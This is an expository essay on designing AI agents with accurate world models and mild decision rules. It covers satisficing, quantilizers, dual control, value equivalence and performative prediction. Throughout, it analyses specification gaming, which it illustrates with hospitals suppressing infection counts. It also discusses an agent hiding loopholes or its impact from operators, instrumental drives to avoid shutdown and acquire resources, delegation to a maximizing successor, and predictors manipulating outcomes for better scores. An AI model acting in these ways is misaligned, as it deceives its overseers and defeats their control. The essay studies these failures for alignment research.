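# Strong Beliefs, Mild Actions: Separating an AI Agent's Pursuit of Accuracy from Its Choice of Actions

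## What it means to believe strongly and act mildly

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task through a series of actions. Early chatbots only answered prompts, but their successors, as Levine observes in *Math for AI safety* (2026), browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. An agent can go wrong because its beliefs about the world are false. It can also go wrong when its beliefs are accurate, by pursuing a badly stated goal so cleverly that it achieves the goal as written and ruins much else. To address both problems, one design proposal would make the agent's beliefs as accurate as possible and have it choose actions without pushing any goal to the extreme. "Strong" here describes the effort that goes into getting beliefs right, so an agent with strong beliefs may be only 50% sure of something if that is what the evidence supports.

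### The two parts of an agent

The proposal assumes that an agent has a world model, which represents how the world is and what would follow from events and actions, and a decision rule, which turns those beliefs and a task into an action. Saying that a machine has beliefs and goals need not imply that it is conscious. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) counts a system as having beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and as having goals if it is optimizing some objective function, a formula that gives each outcome a score.

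Suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce its infection rate. The agent reads patient records and laboratory results, and it can schedule cleaning, remind staff to wash their hands, recommend tests and draft treatment protocols. Its world model might estimate that if nurses remove catheters a day earlier, ward 4 will probably have three bloodstream infections next month instead of five. More generally, the world model supplies P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given action a. A maximizing decision rule multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility U(o), a number that expresses how desirable the outcome is, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. The proposal depends on the fact that other decision rules can use the same probabilities and choose different actions.

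Existing systems sometimes choose actions that conflict with their beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 3,194 decisions by a language model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a simple grid of squares and walls. In three failures chosen as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction anyway. These cases do not show how often this happens, but they do show that an accurate belief does not by itself produce an action that uses it.

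### Why a flawed goal is dangerous to maximize

A hospital's recorded infection rate can fall even when infections don't. One measure proposed for American hospitals counts a case when a blood sample taken on or after the fourth day of a stay grows a harmful bacterium or fungus in the laboratory, so an infection goes uncounted if nobody takes a sample. Schrank and Madaline (2025), in *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, set out the arguments for and against tying hospital payments to this count. The case against includes a forecast that hospitals would lower the count by skipping blood cultures, drawing too little blood, or starting broad antibiotics before taking the sample. These practices also delay treatment and breed resistant bacteria.

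People already do this to a great extent without AI. Official reports in Mongolia put hospital infections at 0.01–0.05% of admissions. *A mixed-methods study of hospital-acquired infections in Mongolia* (Ider, Clements and colleagues, 2011) surveyed all 933 inpatients of two hospitals in one day and found infections in 50 of them, or 5.4%. The first figure counts admissions and the second counts patients in bed on a given day, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of a hundredfold or more. Staff told the researchers that hospitals underreported cases because the authorities punished those that reported them.

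A flawed measure can still be useful. Schrank and Madaline also credit an older measure, which counts bloodstream infections linked to central venous catheters, with a large and real fall in those infections once it affected hospitals' pay. A hospital benefits from the measure when it responds by inserting catheters more cleanly. Problems arise when it looks for whatever lowers the figure most. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, explains why in general terms. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimizes it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The hospital's objective leaves out how many antibiotics doctors prescribe and which patients the hospital admits, so the hospital could improve its figure at once by turning away everyone with a weak immune system.

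More intelligence makes this worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that a more capable system is better at finding loopholes in the objective its operators wrote down. It also gains a reason to hide them, because operators who found a loophole would change the objective, leaving the current one unachieved.

### What mildness asks for

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the most extreme solution. The standard example comes from *Mild optimization*, a page on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about problems in AI alignment. If someone asks a mild optimizer to paint one car pink, it paints one car pink and stops. Taylor and colleagues describe the aim as plans that are clever enough without being maximally clever, and that succeed with fairly high probability.

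Limiting side effects is related to acting mildly but is not the same, because an agent could try as hard as it can to have a small impact. Arbital warns that driving any measure of impact towards zero creates problems of its own. For example, the hospital agent might keep its impact low by making sure that nobody noticed what it had changed. Ideally, the agent would bring side effects fairly low, judge that good enough, and not try to reduce them further.

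A modest target is not enough to make a maximizer act mildly. Suppose a hospital wants an infection rate below 2% by the end of the year, and utility is 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not, so nothing is gained by going lower. Better hygiene and earlier catheter removal would succeed with probability 0.96. Adding a ban on admitting frail patients and control of the laboratory's reporting software would raise that to 0.9999. A maximizer takes the second plan. The probability of hitting the target can always get a little closer to 1, and a maximizer will keep adding effort as long as doing so raises that probability.

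Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, accepting any option above a threshold, allows gentler plans but doesn't favour them. If an agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, the hygiene programme passes, but so does the drastic plan, at 0.9999. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a paperclip factory. If a clever system is asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence, the first strategy it considers may be to make as many as physically possible. Nick Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing for AI agents, acknowledged this flaw. The threshold also permits needlessly poor choices. By the reasoning in Arbital's *Other-izing*, an agent with a plan worth 0.98 could swap it for a worthless one about 3% of the time and still clear 0.95.

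A satisficer might still act mildly by luck, if it found easy plans first. The deeper problem is that it may not remain a satisficer. A reasonably sophisticated agent can write programs, delegate work to them, and perhaps change its own code. Suppose the hospital agent considers handing its task to a new program that minimizes recorded infections by every available means. The program takes an afternoon to write and its expected chance of success is above 0.95, so the satisficing rule permits the handover.

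Arbital distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it to choose how to decide in future would accept keeping it. It is reflectively stable if the agent would also reject becoming, or building, something that decides differently. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer will accept a maximizer as its successor. Its mildness may therefore end the first time it delegates. Mildness can also be lost without building a second AI, since any long piece of reasoning has many steps at which taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a good option at random.

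Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* states the open problem as describing an agent that does not try so hard that it seeks out every loophole, and that does not approve the construction of other agents that try harder. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, are a partial answer. One commenter on the same page does not think mildness needs its own theory. He would have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the agent learn from the rejections, and he considers it an empirical question how hard that would be. He may be right about side effects that people can see, but reviewers tend to overlook things like the hospital's missing blood cultures.

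### The proposal, and the suspicion against it

The proposal separates an agent's world model, M, from its decision rule, D. It sets no limit on epistemic optimization, the search or training that makes M's beliefs and predictions more accurate. M can use more data, more computing power and better search, as long as they improve its accuracy. D must be mild and stay mild. The task enters only through D, so M earns credit for accurate forecasts but not for a fall in infections.

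Accuracy seems safe to push to the limit because a perfectly accurate forecast is just a correct forecast, which is what the hospital wanted. Pushing an infection count as low as possible, by contrast, means leaving patients untested.

Mild action also depends on good forecasts. In Levine's example, a drone with the friendly goal of delivering a pizza is unsafe if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, however restrained its choices are. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) builds a theory of such failures. Its agent learns a world model from data and acts rationally on it, but the models it can represent may not fit the world, and sound decisions based on bad beliefs then lead to misaligned behaviour. An agent that is supposed to keep its side effects small especially needs accurate beliefs, since it must foresee those effects. A capable agent with weak beliefs is also not really an option.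 *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

Taylor and colleagues remark that many present systems are mild only because they lack the resources and the ability to be anything else. A superb world model removes that accidental protection, because an agent that can foresee the effect of every protocol can also foresee which one would empty the infection register. As M improves, keeping the agent mild therefore depends more on D.

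The standing objection to the proposal is broader, namely that M always has choices to make. To inquire, an agent has to decide which records to read, which tests to request, which explanations to consider and when to stop thinking, and each decision can be better or worse for accuracy. An agent that makes all of them as well as possible for the sake of accuracy is still maximizing. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any objective gives a capable system the same instrumental goals, because they help with nearly any aim. Taylor and colleagues list them: keeping its present objective, avoiding destruction, using resources more efficiently, acquiring more of them, and improving its own cognition. The same applies to accuracy, since more computers would improve the forecasts for ward 4 and an agent can't forecast if it is switched off.

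An agent's choices about what to investigate also shape its evidence. In *Epistemic Traps*, an agent's actions produce the data from which it forms its beliefs, and those beliefs justify its next actions. A hospital agent that recommends few blood cultures will see few positive results. It may then conclude that infections are rare, which would make it rational to keep recommending few cultures.

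### Which side gives way

The proposal relies on a difference in what philosophers call direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to conform to the world, while the world is supposed to conform to a desire. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's story about a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In Thompson's summary in *Intention* (1998), when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

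Suppose the hospital agent forecasts three infections on ward 4 and five occur. It can revise its model, as the detective would, and forecast five next time. Or it can act like the shopper and make sure the laboratory confirms only three next month. Either way, the gap between forecast and count closes. An accuracy score measures only the size of that gap, not whether the forecast or the count changed to close it, so another part of the design has to determine which one the agent changes. Levine describes one tradition, active inference, in which perception and action both reduce quantities built from surprise, and a goal is a prediction that the agent works to make true.

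Direction of fit does not provide a ready-made test, either. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, examine the suggestion that a belief tends to vanish when perception contradicts it, whereas a desire tends to persist. But some beliefs persist regardless, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, and a fair-weather fan's desire for a team to win disappears once the team is losing. Requiring the person to accept the contrary perception as evidence makes the definition circular, because accepting something as evidence is already a belief. This objection to the definition does not affect the engineering aim, but it means that a builder has to create the direction of fit and cannot expect to find it by inspection.

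Ordinary training may produce much of this mildness. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) argues that when a training process grades a predictor on one question at a time, the predictor gets no reward for an answer that makes a later question easier. Training would then do little to reinforce manipulation. Wei Dai objected in the comments that training might still produce a system that cares about the number stored as its error, and that such a system, once capable enough, could overwrite the number. Another commenter thought such an elaborate aim was unlikely to arise. Neither commenter had experimental evidence.

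Goals could therefore enter the agent at a number of places. In roughly the order in which a builder would meet them, they are:

1. The division into M and D. If a single process produces both forecasts and choices, what the hospital wants can colour what the agent predicts.
2. Scoring. In performative prediction, announcing a forecast changes the chance that it comes true: a warning about ward 4 sends the cleaners there.
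3. Training. The process may come to favour a predictor for the effects of its answers, which Scientist AI, a plan for a predictor with no stake in outcomes, is meant to prevent.
4. Hypothesis search. Whatever generates candidate explanations for an outbreak may turn out to be a planner itself.
5. Question selection. An agent that chooses what to investigate is already choosing, a worry familiar from the debate over "tool AI", systems that advise and do not act.
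6. Curiosity. A knowledge-seeking agent, whose only goal is to gain information, still has a goal.
7. Experiments. Finding out whether a disinfectant works may mean withholding it from some patients.
8. The decision rule. Here the goal enters on purpose, and its mildness has to hold up against everything M can foresee.

Watching the finished agent may not reveal which of these has happened. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal. An agent that stops recommending blood cultures may be aiming for a low count, or its world model may wrongly predict that the cultures would come back negative.

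## When belief and choice can be computed separately

Splitting a design in two saves a lot of work if the parts are independent. With 1,000 candidate world models and 1,000 candidate decision rules, a builder has 2,000 things to check if each can be tested on its own, but a million if they must be tested in pairs. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, a post that divides an advanced AI into a world model, a search procedure and a process that aims the search at a goal, gives this reason for factoring problems. It adds that the problem, not the builder, determines which parts can vary independently. So before building M and D separately, the builder has to find out whether the agent's task allows it.

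### Where the split is clean

Expected utility theory, the usual model of a rational chooser, keeps beliefs and values in separate functions. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, states are facts outside the agent's control, outcomes are what the agent cares about, and an act is any rule that assigns an outcome to each state. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains Savage's proof that if an agent's preferences among acts are coherent, exactly one probability function fits them, along with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. The hospital could therefore change the agent's utilities so that it cared about antibiotic use as well as infections, without changing any probability in M.

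Savage's theorem covers a single choice. Control theory has a stronger result for an agent that acts repeatedly on imperfect readings. It holds in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, the loss is quadratic, and the noise follows a normal distribution.

Suppose the hospital agent keeps the air pressure in an isolation room slightly below the corridor's, so that germs do not drift out. Let x be the gap in pascals between the actual pressure and the target, and u the agent's adjustment to the fan. Each minute the gap becomes x + u + w, where w is random drift. The agent can measure the gap only with a noisy gauge, so it keeps an estimate, x̂, using a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next gap, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the gauge reading.

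After an adjustment, the true gap is x + u + w and the predicted gap is x̂ + u. The difference is x − x̂ + w, which doesn't depend on u, so the agent is just as uncertain after turning the fan hard as after leaving it alone. If the agent's current error has variance 1, the drift adds 1, and the gauge noise has variance 2, then the prediction error has variance 2. The next reading reduces it to 1, and the same cycle repeats every minute.

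The agent uses the costs only after it has computed its estimate. If it minimizes the expected square of the gap one minute ahead plus c times the square of the adjustment, its best adjustment is −x̂/(1 + c). With an estimate of 4 pascals, it should adjust by −4 when c is 0 and by −2 when c is 1. Changing c does not change the filter. The separation principle extends this to any number of steps. The best controller computes its estimate without using the costs, then acts as if the estimate were true. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a proof that splits the expected cost into a part no control can affect and a squared departure from the rule that would be ideal if the state were fully visible. The result is less obvious than it looks. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), early treatments often overlooked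 that a nonlinear controller makes the signals in the system non-Gaussian.

Control theorists use the term "certainty equivalence" for acting on the estimate as if it were true. A weaker kind of separation holds far more widely. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), the estimator gives the controller a probability distribution over states, given everything the agent has observed, so the controller can take uncertainty into account. The proposal needs this weaker version. Bayes' rule turns data into M's probabilities without using any costs, and D needs nothing from the data except those probabilities. But D may still have to consider how its actions affect the data that M will receive next.

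### When actions change what the agent learns

The adjustment dropped out of the isolation-room calculation because the agent knew what the fan would do. Suppose an electrician has rewired the fan, and the agent no longer knows whether a positive signal raises or lowers the pressure. The gap becomes x + bu, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is no drift or gauge noise, the gap starts at 10, and the penalty is the square of the gap after each minute.

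With one minute left, a signal u makes the gap 10 + u or 10 − u, and the squared gap averages 100 + u², so doing nothing is best. With two minutes left, an agent that does nothing in the first minute still doesn't know which way the fan turns. Doing nothing is then best in the second minute too, and the squared gaps total 200. If the agent instead sends a signal of 1 in the first minute, the gap becomes 11 or 9, and the squared gap averages 101. The agent then knows the sign and can bring the gap to zero in the second minute, so the average total is 101.

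Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, named this problem dual control in 1960. An action has a dual effect when it changes both the state and what the agent will know about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) studies a noisy version in which the agent's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It compares a controller that acts on the mean alone with a cautious one that allows for its uncertainty. When the sign is completely unknown, μ is zero, and both controllers choose an adjustment of zero. Seeing the result of a signal u changes the variance from σ² to σ²Q/(u²σ² + Q), where Q is the variance of the drift. If σ² and Q are both 1, a signal of 3 cuts the variance to a tenth, but a signal of 0 leaves it at 1, so neither controller ever acts or learns. When Klenske and Hennig estimated the loss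 from two-step plans by sampling, the best first signals lay on either side of zero.

The cautious controller has a further weakness, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. It makes smaller adjustments when its estimates are more uncertain, and small adjustments produce little information, so the estimates can stay uncertain indefinitely. This is awkward for the proposal, since many people would want a mild agent to do little when unsure. A mild D can keep M from getting the evidence that would resolve the uncertainty behind D's caution.

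Sensors can also produce a dual effect. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) shows that separation fails when a reading depends on the product of the state and the action, because the estimation error then depends on the action. The hospital agent that recommends few blood cultures faces roughly the same problem.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, tried to identify exactly when a controller can ignore how its actions affect what it learns. For linear dynamics and squared costs, they claimed that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of costs if and only if the actions do not affect the variance of the estimation error. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found that the "only if" half is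 false. Their counterexample has a sensor that sends nothing at first and later reports only whether the state is positive or negative. The first action affects how much that report will reveal, but the most revealing action is zero, which is also what the certainty-equivalent controller chooses.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, look for such agreement by asking whether an action changes the expected later cost. An action may leave that cost unchanged even when it changes what the agent knows. Let the agent's belief about an unknown quantity θ have mean m and variance P, and let J(m, P) be the later cost. An informative action reduces P by some amount η and adds η to the variance of the next estimate. The expected value of J is the same for every η if J satisfies a form of the heat equation,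 ∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m². One solution is J = m² + P, because the action raises the expected square of the next estimate by η and lowers the remaining variance by η. This J is the expected value of θ², a cost that no later decision can alter, so the agent would never use the information and loses nothing by ignoring it.

Elsewhere it does lose something, and it can rarely calculate the ideal amount of probing because, as Klenske and Hennig note, optimal dual control is practically unsolvable in most cases. Engineers therefore use approximations, such as a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty. That bonus is a second objective inside D, so a builder who wants mild actions has to limit it like any other objective. The same difficulty arises when the agent runs experiments.

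Even with the dual effect, the split therefore holds once the data are in, because M can process them without information about the hospital's goals. But D influences which data arrive, so M's accuracy also depends on D.

### When the model has to leave things out

No computer can represent everything in a hospital, so a builder also has to decide which details M should keep. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) argues for keeping the details that help with planning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a planner evaluates a situation with a Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the average value of whatever comes next. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them, even if the models differ in every other way.

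Suppose a patient has a 0.90 chance of no infection tomorrow, a 0.08 chance of a skin infection and a 0.02 chance of a bloodstream infection. If the goal assigns −1 to a bloodstream infection and 0 to the other outcomes, the average value is −0.02. A model with probabilities of 0.98, 0 and 0.02 gives the correct average for this goal, even though it is wrong about skin infections. If the hospital later assigns −0.5 to a skin infection, the correct average becomes −0.06, but the model still gives −0.02.

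Grimm presents the freedom to leave things out as an advantage, since a simpler model can save memory and computation without losing performance. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise contrasts such models with classical ones, which may use capacity on irrelevant parts of the environment. This is a good argument for a system with one fixed task, but a dangerous one for a mild agent, because side effects are what the task leaves out. If M omits antibiotic resistance because the infection count doesn't depend on it, D has no way to keep resistance low.

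A wider set of value functions reduces the problem. Suppose a function is worth 1 if the patient has a skin infection and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of a skin infection, so a model that gets the average right also gets the probability right. A model that does this for every function of this kind has every probability right. Value equivalence for all possible goals is therefore the same as accurate prediction, and the builder is deciding how many goals besides the current one M should be able to serve.

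Even a model trained only on prediction requires a choice about what to predict well. A small model trained to minimize its average error will do best on common events, because a rare and deadly infection adds little to the average. The hospital may reasonably give that infection more weight. Its concerns then influence which questions M answers well, but needn't change the answers themselves. A value-equivalent model lacks this separation, because the goal determines which inaccuracies count as errors at all.

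Present systems mix the two approaches. According to Grimm, value equivalence underlies several successful programs, including MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and video games. Developers of large language models, by contrast, first train a network to predict text, whatever the task. They then train the same network on human ratings and on success at tasks, so it has no internal boundary between M and D. Experiments are needed to determine whether the later training distorts what the network believes.

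Even a detailed M can affect the goal through the concepts it uses. According to *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, the process that aims an AI at its goal is entangled with the world model, because the goal may refer to concepts in that model. Suppose D's instructions mention "infection", and M learns from laboratory records to use that concept for a positive blood culture. D now aims at fewer positive cultures rather than fewer infections, even though its instructions haven't changed. A builder who improves M therefore has to check that D's terms still refer to the same things in the hospital.

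### One set of choices, several possible beliefs

Savage's theorem seems to let an observer recover an agent's beliefs from its choices, but this isn't always possible in a rival theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Savage kept acts, states and outcomes separate, while Jeffrey and Bolker treat them all as events. Each event has a probability P and a value V, the utility the agent expects if the event happens. Demski (2018), in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, builds on ideas from Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant to show geometrically that different pairs of P and V can fit the same preferences.

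Demski plots each event as an arrow whose horizontal part is P and whose vertical part is Q, the product of P and V. When two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. An event's value is the slope of its arrow, and the agent prefers steeper slopes. The axes can be redrawn without changing the order of the slopes. Demski rotates them, but subtracting half of each event's Q from its P and leaving Q unchanged is enough. The following table does this for an agent deciding whether to close a ward that may have an outbreak.

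| Event | P | V | Q | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak, ward closed | 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.10 | 0.300 | −0.33 |
| Outbreak, ward open | 0.25 | −1.2 | −0.30 | 0.400 | −0.75 |
| No outbreak, ward closed | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.86 |
| No outbreak, ward open | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.00 |

An agent with the original numbers values closing the ward at 0.10 and keeping it open at −0.10. An agent with the new numbers values them at about 0.11 and −0.10, so both close the ward. They also rank all other events in the same order, because an event with original value V has new value V/(1 − V/2), which rises with V as long as V is below 2. Their rankings match even though the first agent thinks an outbreak is 50% likely and the second thinks it is 70% likely. The second cares less about the difference that closing makes during an outbreak, which offsets its higher probability.

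With the new numbers, the agent's decision also becomes evidence about the outbreak, whose probability is about 63% if the ward closes and 76% if it stays open. Demski's own example has the same odd feature. One commenter could not see how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact in this way. Demski agreed that the correlation is weird but maintained that it follows from the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. Savage's axioms rule it out, which Demski regards as cheating. Their drawback is that the agent must have preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. Another commenter would avoid the problem by deriving probabilities from rules for coherent belief before introducing utilities.

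That last suggestion comes closest to what a builder can do. If training rewards only the agent's choices, it can't distinguish the 50% agent from the 70% one, and it may produce an M whose numbers mix how likely an outbreak is with how bad it would be. So M has to state its probabilities separately, where people can check them against events. If M gives 100 similar wards a 70% chance of an outbreak and 50 of them have one, M is overestimating the probability, whatever D did with the numbers.

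### Free information and a rule that does not maximize

If M is accurate and D uses its probabilities as intended, more knowledge should lead to better decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a maximizer's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that takes more of the evidence into account. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of the theorem in an unpublished note, and Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

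The proof compares choosing an act without a test and choosing one after seeing the test result. Let f(j, k) be the probability of test result k times the expected utility of act j given that result. Without the test, the agent picks one act for all results and gets max_j Σ_k f(j, k). With the test, it picks the best act for each result and gets Σ_k max_j f(j, k). The second sum can't be smaller, because the best act for a given result does at least as well there as any act chosen in advance. With the original numbers for the ward, an agent without a test closes the ward, with an expected utility of 0.10. With a free and perfect test, it closes the ward if there is an outbreak (utility −0.4) and keeps it open otherwise (utility 1.0), which raises the expected utility to 0.30.

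Good's theorem has exceptions even for maximizers. In *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He says it must be dry because he lit it to make sure, but lighting it used it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. The theorem also fails in Jeffrey's theory, where an agent may avoid free information because looking at it is itself a sign of bad news.

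Mild agents are subject to a different exception. Consider a satisficer that accepts any act with an expected payoff of at least 0.6 and picks at random among the acceptable ones. Act A always yields 0.9. Act B yields 0.6 if some state S holds and 0 otherwise, and S has probability 0.5. Without further information, B has an expected payoff of 0.3, so only A is acceptable and the agent gets 0.9. Now suppose the agent learns for free whether S holds. If S is false, it still takes A. If S is true, B yields 0.6 and becomes acceptable, so the agent picks at random between A and B and gets 0.75 on average. The free information therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff from 0.9 to (0.9 + 0.75)/2 = 0.825.

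The example also works without certainty and with B above the threshold instead of exactly at it. For instance, the threshold could be lowered to 0.5, and a test that is right 90% of the time could replace the perfect information. When the test indicates S, B is worth 0.54, which passes the threshold, so the agent picks at random and its pick is worth 0.72. When the test indicates the opposite, the agent takes A. The average is 0.81. In both versions, better information improves M's beliefs but leaves the agent worse off, because it makes a poorer act acceptable.

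Good's proof fails at the step where the informed agent takes the best act for each result. Skyrms illustrates this hidden assumption with a compulsive loser, who updates his beliefs correctly and then chooses the worst act available. The satisficer is a much milder case. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains mathematically why maximizers avoid this problem. On a plot of a maximizer's expected utility against its probability for S, each act is a straight line and the agent always follows the highest one, so the curve never bends downwards. The satisficer's curve drops as soon as B becomes acceptable.

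*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates Good's result for AI alignment, saying that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. This isn't guaranteed for a satisficer. The satisficer in this example would not refuse the information, since its payoff meets the threshold whether or not it looks. But a training process that rewarded the whole agent for its payoff would favour the version that stayed ignorant of S, whose payoff is 0.9 rather than 0.825. The proposal avoids this training pressure by giving M credit only for its forecasts. A builder could reintroduce the pressure by comparing several finished agents' payoffs and keeping the best agent.

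A satisficer can avoid the loss without maximizing if it chooses an act before it looks at the result. After looking, it keeps that act unless the act has fallen below the threshold, and it switches only to one that is above. Whatever the result, it then does at least as well, by its updated beliefs, as it would have done by ignoring the result, which is all Good's inequality requires. In the example, it keeps A and gets 0.9 whether or not S holds. The rule does not fix the satisficer's other weakness, its willingness to hand its task to a maximizer.

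## Scoring predictions that change what they predict

The proposal gives M credit only for its forecasts, so a builder needs a way to grade them. The usual tool is a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. One strictly proper rule, the Brier score, charges a loss of (p − y)², where p is the announced probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the average loss is

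(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second measures the event's unpredictability, which remains even when the forecast is perfect. If ward 4 has a 30% chance of an outbreak, the average penalty is 0.21 for announcing 0.3 and 0.25 for announcing 0.5, so the honest forecast does better.

This reasoning assumes that q stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. McCarthy listed this assumption in an early paper on scoring rules in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption often fails. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the hypothetical example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the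 number of books at home to predict a child's success at school. When an announcement can change q, a forecaster can reduce its loss in two ways, which the score rewards equally: by being right, which shrinks the first term, or by making the event nearly certain or nearly impossible, which shrinks the second.

### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast p that a bank will suffer a run. Depositors react, and the actual probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces. Putting q = 0.1 + 0.8p into the formula gives an average loss of 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p). This loss is 0.25 at the honest forecast of 0.5, the highest possible, and only 0.1 when p is 0 or 1.

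If the newspaper prints 1, the probability of a run climbs to 0.9. The forecast is wrong by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and the remaining unpredictability adds 0.09. A predictor that takes its own influence into account will therefore announce 0 or 1. The score does not favour either, although announcing 0 leaves the bank with a 10% risk of a run and announcing 1 raises that risk to 90%.

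The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The penalty for false certainty has no limit, so announcing 1 no longer gives the best score. But the best-scoring forecast is still about 0.96 or 0.04, when the actual probability is about 0.87 or 0.13.

Whether a predictor drifts towards such answers depends on what its training holds fixed. Suppose it currently forecasts 0.6, which makes the actual probability 0.58. Training that treats 0.58 as fixed will lower the forecast slightly, and repeated rounds will bring it to 0.5. Training that accounts for how depositors react to the forecast will raise the forecast instead, because the loss falls as p moves away from 0.5. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, call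 a forecast performatively stable if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces, as 0.5 is here. They call it performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when its effect on the outcomes is included, as 0 and 1 do.

### What a better scoring rule can secure

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper rule fixes this for every possible reaction. For any such rule, they can construct a public whose reaction makes only one forecast self-consistent, yet a different forecast scores better. If the reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except perhaps at the extremes.

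Even a weak influence can make an inaccurate forecast score better than an honest one. In the bank example, symmetry around 0.5 keeps the honest forecast best until the probability moves by more than half as much as the forecast. If the probability is instead 0.24 + 0.2p, a reaction only a quarter as strong, the self-consistent forecast is 0.3, with a loss of 0.21. Announcing 0.233 makes the actual probability 0.287 and reduces the loss to 0.207, so the predictor understates the risk by about five percentage points for a tiny gain. This error equals the upper bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive for the Brier score with two outcomes, which is the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 random reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast differed from the actual distribution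 by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

For yes-or-no questions, if the builder knows a limit on how much a prediction can influence the outcome, some scoring rule will keep the error as small as the builder likes. But every rule that does this penalizes mistakes very unevenly. A mistake near 2/3 may be penalized exponentially more than the same mistake near 1/2, and a model trained this way may hardly learn to forecast even chances. Most of what a hospital wants to know, such as which organism will cause the next outbreak, has more than two possible answers. For these questions, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the influence is weak, the smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to it.

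### Whether training finds the loophole

These theorems describe what a score rewards, but, as Demski argued, training that grades one question at a time may do little to reinforce manipulation. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists four ways manipulation might still arise. A model may search over possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers may select among models by their results. A model trained only on past events may generalize badly when it starts making forecasts that people act on. Future training methods may not work by gradually correcting errors.

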